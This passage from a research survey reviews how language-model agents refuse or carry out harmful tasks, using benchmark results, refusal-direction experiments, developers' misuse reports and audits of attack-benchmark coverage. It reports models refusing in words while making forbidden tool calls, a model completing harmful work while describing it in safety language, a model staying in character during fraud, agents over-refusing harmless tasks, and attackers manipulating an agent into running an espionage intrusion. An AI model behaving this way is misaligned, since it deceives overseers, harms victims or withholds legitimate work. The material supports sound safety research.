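Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote chat versions of some tasks, which the model could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models also refused more in chat, but only by about seven points each, or a few requests. The chat versions were similar but not identical to the agent tasks, so differences in content could explain part of the gap.

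In *SAFEARENA*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) tested agents on working copies of four kinds of website: a forum, an online shop, a code-sharing platform and a shop-management system. They wrote 250 harmful tasks, some with an AI model's help, and paired each with a similar harmless one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64.0% of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o 31.4%, GPT-4o mini 30.0%, Llama 3.2 90B 11.4% and Qwen2-VL 72B 0.7%. Many of the harmful tasks include the abusive message the agent is meant to post, which should have made the harm easy to recognize.

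A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do, because an agent that never refuses may still fail at the task. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, struggled with both harmful and harmless tasks. Tur and colleagues report two harmful completion rates for GPT-4o, 34.7% and 22.8%, apparently because an AI judge and an automatic check scored its runs differently.

The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that stops partway through a task may already have sent something, whereas a chatbot that stops halfway through an answer has at worst revealed half of it. Human reviewers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.8% of the harmful tasks immediately and another 45.1% after it had started work. Tur and colleagues count both as refusals. They found low refusal rates but did not test the same requests in chat, so they could not measure how much the tools had lowered those rates.

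### Refusing and acting at the same time

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model refuses in words but makes a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. In February 2026, they tested six models in simulated workplaces in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each workplace had seven harmful scenarios.

The experiment used three versions of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised, and one urged it to use tools freely. After errors were removed, 13,533 harmful runs remained, along with 3,887 legitimate ones for comparison. The table gives results for the harmful runs.

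| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, urged to use tools | Refused in words but made a forbidden call, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% |
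| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% |

For most models, few forbidden tool calls came with a written refusal. Grok made a forbidden call in about two-thirds of neutral runs, but it both made one and refused in words in only 4% of all neutral runs. GPT-5.2 was the exception, and anyone monitoring only its written replies would have been badly misled. When the prompt urged it to use tools, it refused in words 266 times, and 211 of those interactions (79.3%) also included a forbidden call. The corresponding figure for Claude was 7.2%.

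Some of the contradictory cases are less serious than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, which comes after all the tool calls, so a model could look up private records and then decline to reveal them. The model still should not have made the lookup, but they counted a case as contradictory only if the reply contained none of the personal data they had planted.

Their results also mix coverage with robustness, because five of the seven scenarios in each workplace used jailbreak techniques. The model had tools in every run, so the study can't show whether it would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat.

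Claude's lead comes largely from using tools less. It made no tool calls in 74% of neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This second comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude because it excludes runs with no calls, and making no call is often the right response to a harmful request. DeepSeek's odd improvement when urged to use tools also came mainly from making fewer calls.

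One of Claude's failures suggests why a model might recognise a harmful request and act on it anyway. In its written reasoning, Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak and rejected the role it was supposed to play. It then proposed using the tools as normal and letting their access controls decide what the user could see, and requested four secret credentials. Relying on access controls would be reasonable in a workplace where every tool checks permissions, but a model usually can't tell whether its tools do. In that run, separate software blocked the requests. Across the study, such blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

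### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta et al., October 2026) compared each model's response in chat with its response to a matching request when it had tools. This comes closer to testing whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use.

The dataset has 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half harmless. The prompts come in matched triples: a plain chat request, a similar request to a model with tools, and a version of the tool request with added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. The triples vary in phrasing and in whether the system prompt is neutral, stresses safety or encourages tool use. This gives 384 harmful triples for each model.

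Each of the four fields has five tools, and each tool has one forbidden action, for a total of 20. Simple rules check the model's calls for signs of these actions, such as a request for protected data, a missing approval, or private information going to an unapproved recipient. The rules wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs with harmless requests. The tools never ran, so the scores measure what the models tried to do.

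Gupta and colleagues' main measure is conditioned divergence:

*conditioned divergence* = (requests refused in chat but acted on unsafely with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Dividing by the number of chat refusals, rather than by all harmful requests, leaves out requests the model would have helped with anyway. For example, Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful chat requests, or about 289. When it had tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those, so its conditioned divergence is 150 ÷ 289, or 51.9%.

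The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model acted unsafely on requests it had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe with tools (conditioned divergence) | Of the rest, unsafe with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | about 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | about 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | about 48% |
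| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | about 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | about 14% |

The third column would contain only zeros if refusals in chat always carried over to tool use. Qwen's results are fairly close to what we would see if refusals did not carry over at all and the requests were otherwise alike, which is that the third and fourth columns would match. Llama was roughly half as likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused the request in chat, so a refusal was a useful sign of how it would act but far from a guarantee.

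Command R's low figure may mostly reflect how rarely it used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It was also reluctant to use tools for harmless requests. Across the five models, between 73% and 100% of the harmful requests that led to a tool call led to an unsafe one.

Added pressure made less difference than having tools at all. It raised Qwen's conditioned divergence to 65.7% and Mistral's to 34.7%, while the other three models stayed the same or did slightly better. Most of the failures are therefore coverage gaps, since the models acted on requests that did not try to defeat a safeguard. (Some of the ordinary requests did use role play or another justification, so not all of them were completely plain.)

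Conditioned divergence probably includes some ordinary inconsistency, because a model that refuses one wording of a request in chat might answer another, even without tools. Testing a second chat wording of every request would give a baseline to subtract.

### What happens inside the models

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They averaged these points for harmful chat requests (μ<sub>harmful</sub>) and for harmless ones (μ<sub>harmless</sub>), and drew a line from one average to the other:

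*r* = (μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>) ÷ ‖μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>‖

The double bars mean the length of the line, so *r* records only its direction. Researchers call this a refusal direction because, in some models, moving the internal activity along it makes refusals more or less likely. For a new request, the activation *r* · *x* measures how far *x*, the model's internal activity just before it starts to respond, lies in the refusal direction.

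In four of the five models, the average activation on harmful requests was lower with tools than in chat. Llama showed no clear change. In all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. This means that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A weakened refusal signal could therefore explain the unsafe calls. To test this, Gupta and colleagues reset the activation in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run, without changing the rest of the model's activity. If the weakened signal were the whole explanation, the reset should have stopped nearly all the unsafe calls. It stopped only 13% of them in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R.

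Intervening on the refusal direction stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe tool calls, but almost entirely because the model no longer called any tool. The same was true to a lesser extent of the other models. Qwen made no call in 15% of the cases where it had made an unsafe one, and a safe call in 9%. Of the calls the altered models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The refusal direction seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

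Raising the activation above its chat value had a similar drawback. In Mistral and Llama, an increase large enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of tool calls for harmless requests. In Qwen, it turned half the output into nonsense. A smaller increase in Mistral did not reduce harmless tool use, but it cut unsafe calls only from 27% to 17%.

Restoring one signal was not enough, possibly because refusal also depends on other directions, other layers or later points in the response. The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models, since Gupta and colleagues calculated it from harmful and harmless requests rather than from refusals and answers. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma made them refuse more harmful chat requests, whereas removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse fewer.

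### Tools or wording

The biggest weakness in Gupta and colleagues' comparison is that the wording changes along with the tools, since only the tool requests name a tool to use. A request to run the case-file search tool may look routine even when it has the same purpose as a chat request the model refused. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the tools.

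Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closer to doing so. They took AgentHarm tasks that contain no hint about which tool to use, kept the text of each task the same, and varied only the tools and the surrounding instructions. In the first condition, the model had no tools and answered in chat. In the second, it still had no tools but was told to behave like an agent. In the third, it could see the tools but was told to answer in prose. In the last, it had the tools and was told to carry out the task.

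Telling a model to behave like an agent made little consistent difference. The table shows refusal rates for the other conditions. For the third condition, it uses the version without an instruction to make tool calls.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible, asked to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
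| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

All eight models refused less often once they could see the tools, even though they were told to answer in prose. Seeing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals, depending on the model, and the rest came when the models were told to act. Tools therefore seem to weaken refusals by themselves, but the wording of the instruction matters too, and Gupta and colleagues' figures probably include both effects.

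An AI judge decided whether a chat reply was a refusal, while software looked for the relevant tool calls in the conditions with tools. This is a flaw in the comparison because the two methods will make different mistakes, but it seems unlikely to explain a drop from 94.1% to 9.6%.

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined whether the models had failed to recognise the harm. A measure of harm fitted to the models' internal activity in chat still distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well when the models had tools. At the same harm score, the models refused less often with tools than in chat, especially when the score was fairly low. For openly malicious requests like those in AgentHarm, the main problem therefore seems to be that the models detect the harm but don't refuse. This may not apply to requests where a model has to infer the harm.

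Refusing in words and withholding a tool call are partly linked. Nawal and colleagues tested seven small open models with a tool that fetches a web page, and 33.6% of the calls the models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. Training the models on written refusals alone still reduced harmful calls by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in the three models that kept using the tool normally for harmless requests, although each figure comes from a single training run.

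A model can still cause harm without calling the tool. One of the models, Mistral-7B, rarely called the tool for harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from memory about two-thirds of the time. A test that counted only tool calls would have rated it as very safe.

Safety instructions also narrow the gap, but how much varies widely between models. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a system prompt that stressed safety reduced conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 63% to 39% in Qwen, compared with a neutral prompt. Mistral barely changed. A product with a careful system prompt may therefore be much safer than the bare model. But an instruction that made a model use tools less would also lower the figure, so testers need to check that the model still completes harmless tasks.

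### Current frontier models

The matched comparisons cover open models of up to 70 billion parameters and leading models from 2024, all far weaker than today's best. Gupta and colleagues found no link between size and conditioned divergence, but they tested only five models, each from a different developer, which is weak evidence about a trend. Leading developers may also have offset the effects of agentic fine-tuning by adding agent examples to their safety training.

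Anthropic's safety documents for its 2026 models cover misuse of agents separately. The documents for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describe tests of malicious use of coding agents and computer-use agents (which operate a computer through its screen), and of whether the model will run an influence operation by itself. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests. These results show how a new model compares with older ones, but measuring the gap between what a model refuses in conversation and what it does through tools also requires testing matching chat requests.

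Refusal rates for plain malicious tasks are now fairly high in some models. According to a second-hand account, CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused about 88% of malicious computer-use tasks without additional protections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 78%. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reran a set of AgentHarm tasks and found that Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1%, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 95.5%. The paper detected refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot", which is a weak method for agents because a reply can contain such a phrase and also a harmful tool call.

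*ANCHOR* (2026) used an AI auditor to test command-line agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 refused none of the tasks in 30 runs. The auditor may have made the requests look more legitimate than plain harmful requests, so the lack of refusals could be a failure of robustness. Two GPT-5.2 runs were first counted as refusals, but people who checked them found that the model had completed the harmful work and described it in the language of safety.

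Small changes in the setting can also greatly affect how often a model refuses. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in one test and none in another. Some of its refusals cited the target's web address as evidence that the site was real, and the paper argues that the models relied too much on this clue. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, attempted at least about 95% of harmful tasks, whichever model they used. Many of these tasks start from a harmless instruction, so not all of them involve misuse, but the result suggests that a model's refusal rate may not hold once another company builds an agent around it.

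The best recent results come from *SEAM* (2026), a November study of computer-use agents. It tests whether an agent notices harm that becomes clear only when the agent connects information from different screens. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome. Effort is the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model and setting | Took the harmful action | Never finished the harmful task | Completed the harmless twin |
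|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.4% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, no extended reasoning | 0.7% | 0.9% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 26.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 94.7% | 24.2% |

Opus 5.5 did very well on the harmful tasks. It never took the harmful action, and it stopped and named the risk in 90.3% of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.2% rate of harmful action at high effort means much less, because the agent usually repeated itself without making progress until it ran out of steps, and it often did the same on harmless tasks. Even Opus 5.5 stopped or changed course on about a fifth of the harmless versions of the tasks, which is a high rate of over-refusal for an agent people rely on to finish work.

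These results make it unlikely that the best current models fail as often as Qwen3-14B did, at least when the harm is fairly clear. It is still unclear whether they act on some requests that they would refuse in chat. Gupta and colleagues' prompts could help answer this with little effort, since their rules only check the calls a model tries to make and nobody has to run the tools.

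## What records of real misuse add

Researchers chose the requests in every test described so far, but records of misuse show what people wanted from the models, which can be quite different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that had Claude draft employment contracts and recommend which staff to dismiss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network, probably in Cambodia, whose members used ChatGPT to translate messages between supervisors and workers. A test of propaganda or fraud would probably ask for a fake news story or a scam message and leave out the office work that keeps an operation going.

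Records of real misuse are more useful for finding gaps than for measuring them. A company can count the harmful accounts it catches but not the ones it misses, so it can't calculate a failure rate from its records. The records also often leave out whether a request was plain or disguised, which makes it hard to tell poor coverage from poor robustness.

### How Anthropic mapped 832 banned accounts

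The largest published analysis of this kind, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The analysis leaves out other accounts banned for cyber misuse in the same period because they lacked enough detail about what the user had done.

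Guru and colleagues compared this activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. ATT&CK groups methods by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Under each tactic, it lists techniques, which are specific ways to achieve that aim. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

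They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: the threat the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Someone who used Claude to write working malware would then score zero if investigators knew of no victim. Adding the parts gives such a case a score above zero, but it also means that the score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

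### Preparation and live intrusions

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. The table shows how many used it for some of the most common purposes and for lateral movement (moving from one computer to another inside a network).

| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
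| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no technique that predicted a high score better. The users with the highest scores were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use certain other techniques from inside a compromised network, such as stealing stored passwords.

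The scoring may exaggerate the link between live intrusions and high scores, since someone already inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact. The link still makes sense, because a person moving through a network already has a victim, while someone writing malware may never harm anyone.

Other signs that investigators traditionally rely on were less useful. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its score, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill was about as weak an indicator. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but their scores were not clearly different from those of users who used only the chat interface.

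These results are a reason not to design tests around the most common kinds of misuse. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of observations, so a test set with the same proportions would barely cover it.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the year to about 56% in the second six months. Over the same period, observations of users looking for accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while observations of phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other access) fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people, including people with little skill, are using Claude for live operations.

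They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk users and 500 higher-risk users misuse Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 20% of each group in the first half, it finds 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% of the accounts it finds are higher-risk. If it catches 50% of the higher-risk users in the second half but still 20% of the low-risk users, that share rises to 56% with no change in anyone's behaviour.

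Better detection could explain the whole rise only if detection of serious misuse had become two and a half times as good relative to detection of the rest. That is a big improvement for six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But Claude also became more capable during the year, which could have increased its contribution to each case even if people asked for the same things. Because the 832 accounts are a selection, we can't tell from them whether the total number of people misusing Claude grew.

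### An operation made of familiar techniques

The account with the highest score belonged to a group that used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed the case that November. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies, and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

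The attackers connected Claude Code to existing security-testing software, which let it act on a network instead of just advising them. Claude ran the software, interpreted the results and decided what to do next, from finding targets to taking data. These tasks cover most of the attack lifecycle, the stages of a harmful operation from first idea to execution. The attackers also manipulated Claude into doing the work, so the case involved weak robustness as well as any gap in coverage.

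Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, but its range of techniques was not unusual. It used 30, compared with 16 for the median account, but dozens of medium-risk users used about as many and several low-risk users used more.

All 13,873 observations in the study fitted the ATT&CK catalogue, including those from the espionage campaign. This is weak evidence of the catalogue's coverage, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts they could map and then looked for techniques in them. The campaign was unusual because an AI system ran the sequence of steps, changed course in response to what it found and acted without waiting for a person. Version 18 of the catalogue had no entry for any of these behaviours.

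Two invented accounts show why the omission matters.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques in the record | 20 | The same 20 |
| What the model does | Writes scripts when asked | Runs the software itself |
| Who chooses the next step | A person | The model, based on the last result |
| Victims at one time | One | Many |

A monitoring system that compared each account with a list of techniques would give both accounts the same result. The list would include everything they did, so the system's designers could reasonably claim complete coverage of the list. But the system would miss that the second account was running a whole operation, with far less human labour per victim.

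A safeguard that blocked every technique on the list would stop both accounts, but it would also hinder security staff who test their own networks. If it allows such dual-use steps, it can let through an operation that consists mostly of them.

Like a misuse category, a technique describes what happens to the victim. It does not record whether the model explained the step, planned it or carried it out. A team could therefore write a test question for each of the 482 techniques and never test an agent that carries out twenty of them in a row. A team makes the same mistake if it tests every kind of weapon with factual questions but leaves out requests for a plan.

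Anthropic is developing ways to detect these patterns, such as many steps carried out without a person, which requires looking beyond a single request to more of an account's activity. Guru and colleagues also want MITRE to add categories that apply across techniques. MITRE has updated the catalogue since their study. Its *Updates* (2026) describes version 20, released in October, which has 15 tactics and adds techniques that involve AI, as well as an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Entries for particular uses of AI will help, but they would leave the same gap unless at least one describes how an agent connects the steps.

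The argument about orchestration relies heavily on one campaign, which Anthropic had investigated and publicised before publishing the scores. The campaign's perfect score is therefore not independent evidence that it was unusually dangerous. But the comparison of technique counts doesn't depend on that score, and later cases suggest that other groups have adopted the same approach.

### Seven areas of harm

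Anthropic's September report describes many of these later cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and unauthorised distillation. Distillation differs from the others because Anthropic is the immediate victim, though the company argues that a model trained on Claude's outputs would lack Claude's safeguards.

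Most of the cyber operations used AI to carry out or coordinate the work. In the least autonomous cases, people used Claude to help write malicious software. Others chose each target themselves and told Claude to run commands against the victim. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents attacked several victims for hours or days with very little supervision. Some attackers used agent software that anyone can download, so they didn't need the skill to build their own.

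In the earlier analysis, only 6.5% of accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Much of the sharp difference between that analysis and the newer cases probably comes from how Anthropic chose the cases. The September report covers the most notable and novel ones, while the 832 accounts in the earlier analysis include many people who did little more than write malware. The newer cases show that several kinds of group now run operations through agents, but they are poor evidence of how common this is.

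People still made the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic also reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. Autonomy lets an attacker work faster and reach more victims, but it isn't a measure of harm, so a safeguard that detected only autonomous agents would miss some of the worst cases.

The report also reveals a gap in a whole category, conventional weapons. Since November 2025, Anthropic has found people using Claude to develop software for these weapons, including a group in Yemen that worked on guided rockets. Its safeguards blocked many of that group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was using Claude for operational support, to work out what had gone wrong. This real misuse led Anthropic to extend its strongest type of protection,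 classifiers, to high-yield explosives and weapons development, a threat that developers had largely passed over in their rankings.

Two linked Iranian units asked Claude for help monitoring Iran's population. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but it let through many of the requests to build surveillance software. Much of that programming looks like ordinary software work, so its harm is less obvious than that of profiling a named dissident. A test made up of requests to profile people would therefore have made Claude's safeguards look much stronger than they proved to be with these users.

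Requests for supplies can look even more ordinary. A Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotations for goods with military uses, and work out how to route the goods through other countries. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". Travel schedules and supply lists pose the same problem, but the evidence here comes from an actual operation. Some of the buyer's documents openly described the aim of evading European trade controls, so a check that looked at them together with the requests would have had more evidence of the buyer's intent.

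An apparent gap in a safeguard can be a deliberate choice. In two cases, researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's biology classifier let most of it through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to block research on new compounds. Anthropic doesn't allege that the researchers meant any harm. Whether these cases count as failures depends on what you think the safeguard should cover. Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

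The same classifier seems to have worked well in the area Anthropic designed it for. A researcher planning experiments on dangerous strains of bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited. The company is judging its own product, but its estimate is plausible given how old the models were.

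### Operations spread over several services

Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop an operation, because the people behind it can use other models or do the work themselves. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against a leading Japanese politician. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

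A refusal test would correctly count the first exchange as a success, because the model declined to plan the campaign. Few tests include requests like the second. Editing a report adds little to a campaign that has already begun, so the direct harm was probably small, but the request gave OpenAI useful information about activity it could not otherwise have seen. Investigators searched online and found matching posts, which had attracted almost no attention.

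A model may also refuse the offensive part of an operation and help with the rest. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that asked for posts insulting a Chinese dissident. The models refused, but the same group used ChatGPT to write other social media posts, edit work reports and help automate its work across several platforms. Code that manages social media accounts has many legitimate uses, so only the group's other requests would reveal what the code was for. OpenAI found little sign that real people engaged with the posts.

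The model's contribution may not determine how much effect an operation has. In another case, a user linked to a Russian network generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different accounts on X. One post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827. The difference in followers explains the gap in views much better than anything ChatGPT wrote. Refusing to write the posts would still have made more work for the network, but the network would have kept its main advantage, the account with the large following.

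Some operations use several models for different jobs. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. A model from another developer suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures. According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the company was deceiving its customers for money.

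In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress. Claude stayed in character anyway, so the problem in those conversations was a failure to refuse. In most of the others, even a better-trained model might have found no sign of fraud, because the evidence was in the apps' design and payment system.

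Each developer's records cover only its own part of an operation like this. They also consist largely of what users typed, which may be boastful or false. OpenAI could not confirm, for example, that the Cambodian scammers were really making thousands of dollars a day. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing leads. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, Anthropic investigated and found a political campaign in Kenya using Claude to produce posts in batches of 50.

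## Measuring coverage and testing for gaps

Records of misuse reveal a gap only after someone has exploited it. Developers and outside testers hope to find gaps earlier with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that they can run on many models. A benchmark can reveal gaps only in the combinations it tests. Two groups of researchers have recently audited the benchmarks.

### What tests of attacks leave out

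In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) studied tests of attacks on language models. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers published since the start of 2023 and compiled a list of 507 attack types. The list includes 106 types that none of the papers mentioned, which the researchers added from other security writing and their own reasoning.

They then placed every type on a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: harmful text, control of the model's tools, private information, or disruption of the service. The six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. The three main public benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench tests whether attacks can make a model produce harmful text. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in material it reads.

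| What the attacker wants | Technique | Benchmarks | Attack types in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Manipulating instructions | HarmBench (partly) | 78 |
| Harmful text | Persuasion | HarmBench | 108 |
| Harmful text | Disguised wording | HarmBench | 125 |
| Harmful text | Images or sound | HarmBench (partly) | 53 |
| Control of tools | Planted instructions | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | 45 |
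| Private information | Planted instructions | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | 0 |

Those six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, or about 80%. Both percentages come from the same formula:

*coverage* = Σ (*w* × *t*) ÷ Σ *w*

For each cell, *t* is 1 if a benchmark tests it and 0 if none does, and *w* is the cell's weight. If every weight is 1, coverage is 6 ÷ 24. If a cell's weight is the number of attack types in it, coverage is 409 ÷ 507.

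The first figure measures how many distinct kinds of attack have a public test, and the second measures the share of what researchers have studied that falls in a tested cell. Iyer and colleagues prefer the first, because a cell may contain few attack types only because few people have studied it. That is a good reason not to rely on the 80%, but weighting cells equally is also a judgement, and the result depends on how the cells are divided. For example, splitting the service disruption row into its three main forms would lower coverage to 6 of 36 cells, or 17%, without any change in the tests. Ideally, a developer would weight each cell by the harm it could lead to, but nobody knows this well enough to put it into a formula.

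The 80% figure is also generous because a cell counts as covered after a single test. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods, while the four cells it covers contain 364 types. Without the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly, coverage falls to 17% of cells and 55% of types.

The survey of 932 papers produced no attack type for the cell in the last row of the table, even though two benchmarks already test whether planted instructions can make an agent leak private information. Sorting attacks into cells is also approximate, since a second language model put only 80.5% of a sample of attacks in the same cell as the first. This matters less for the 25% figure, because the researchers matched the benchmarks to cells by hand. Another three well-known benchmarks covered no additional cells.

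The audit mainly tests robustness, because its grid sorts requests by attack technique rather than by misuse category. A question about fraud and a question about explosives belong in the same cell if they are disguised in the same way, and a plain request for an attack schedule doesn't belong in any cell.

Untested cells also make a safeguard's overall success rate very uncertain. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in the tested cells, which carry 25% of the weight. Its overall refusal rate could be anywhere from 22.5%, if it refuses no harmful requests in the untested cells, to 97.5%, if it refuses all of them. More testing inside the same cells would barely narrow this range.

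### Forty benchmarks for agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They listed ten kinds of risk and recorded which ones each benchmark was mainly designed to test. Some benchmarks have several aims, so the counts for the ten risks add up to more than 40.

| Risk | Benchmarks that mainly test it |
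|---|---|
| Harmful tasks requested by the user | 4 |
| Instructions planted by an attacker | 5 |
| Mistakes in the use of tools | 5 |
| Reaching a goal by unacceptable means | 4 |
| Interactions between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Leaks of private data | 6 |
| Unreliable behaviour | 0 |

Only the first row covers users who want help doing harm. The list omits SAFEARENA, Tur and colleagues' test of web agents, so there are at least five benchmarks for this risk. That is still few, given that refusal training is meant to address it, and nearly twice as many benchmarks cover interactions between agents.

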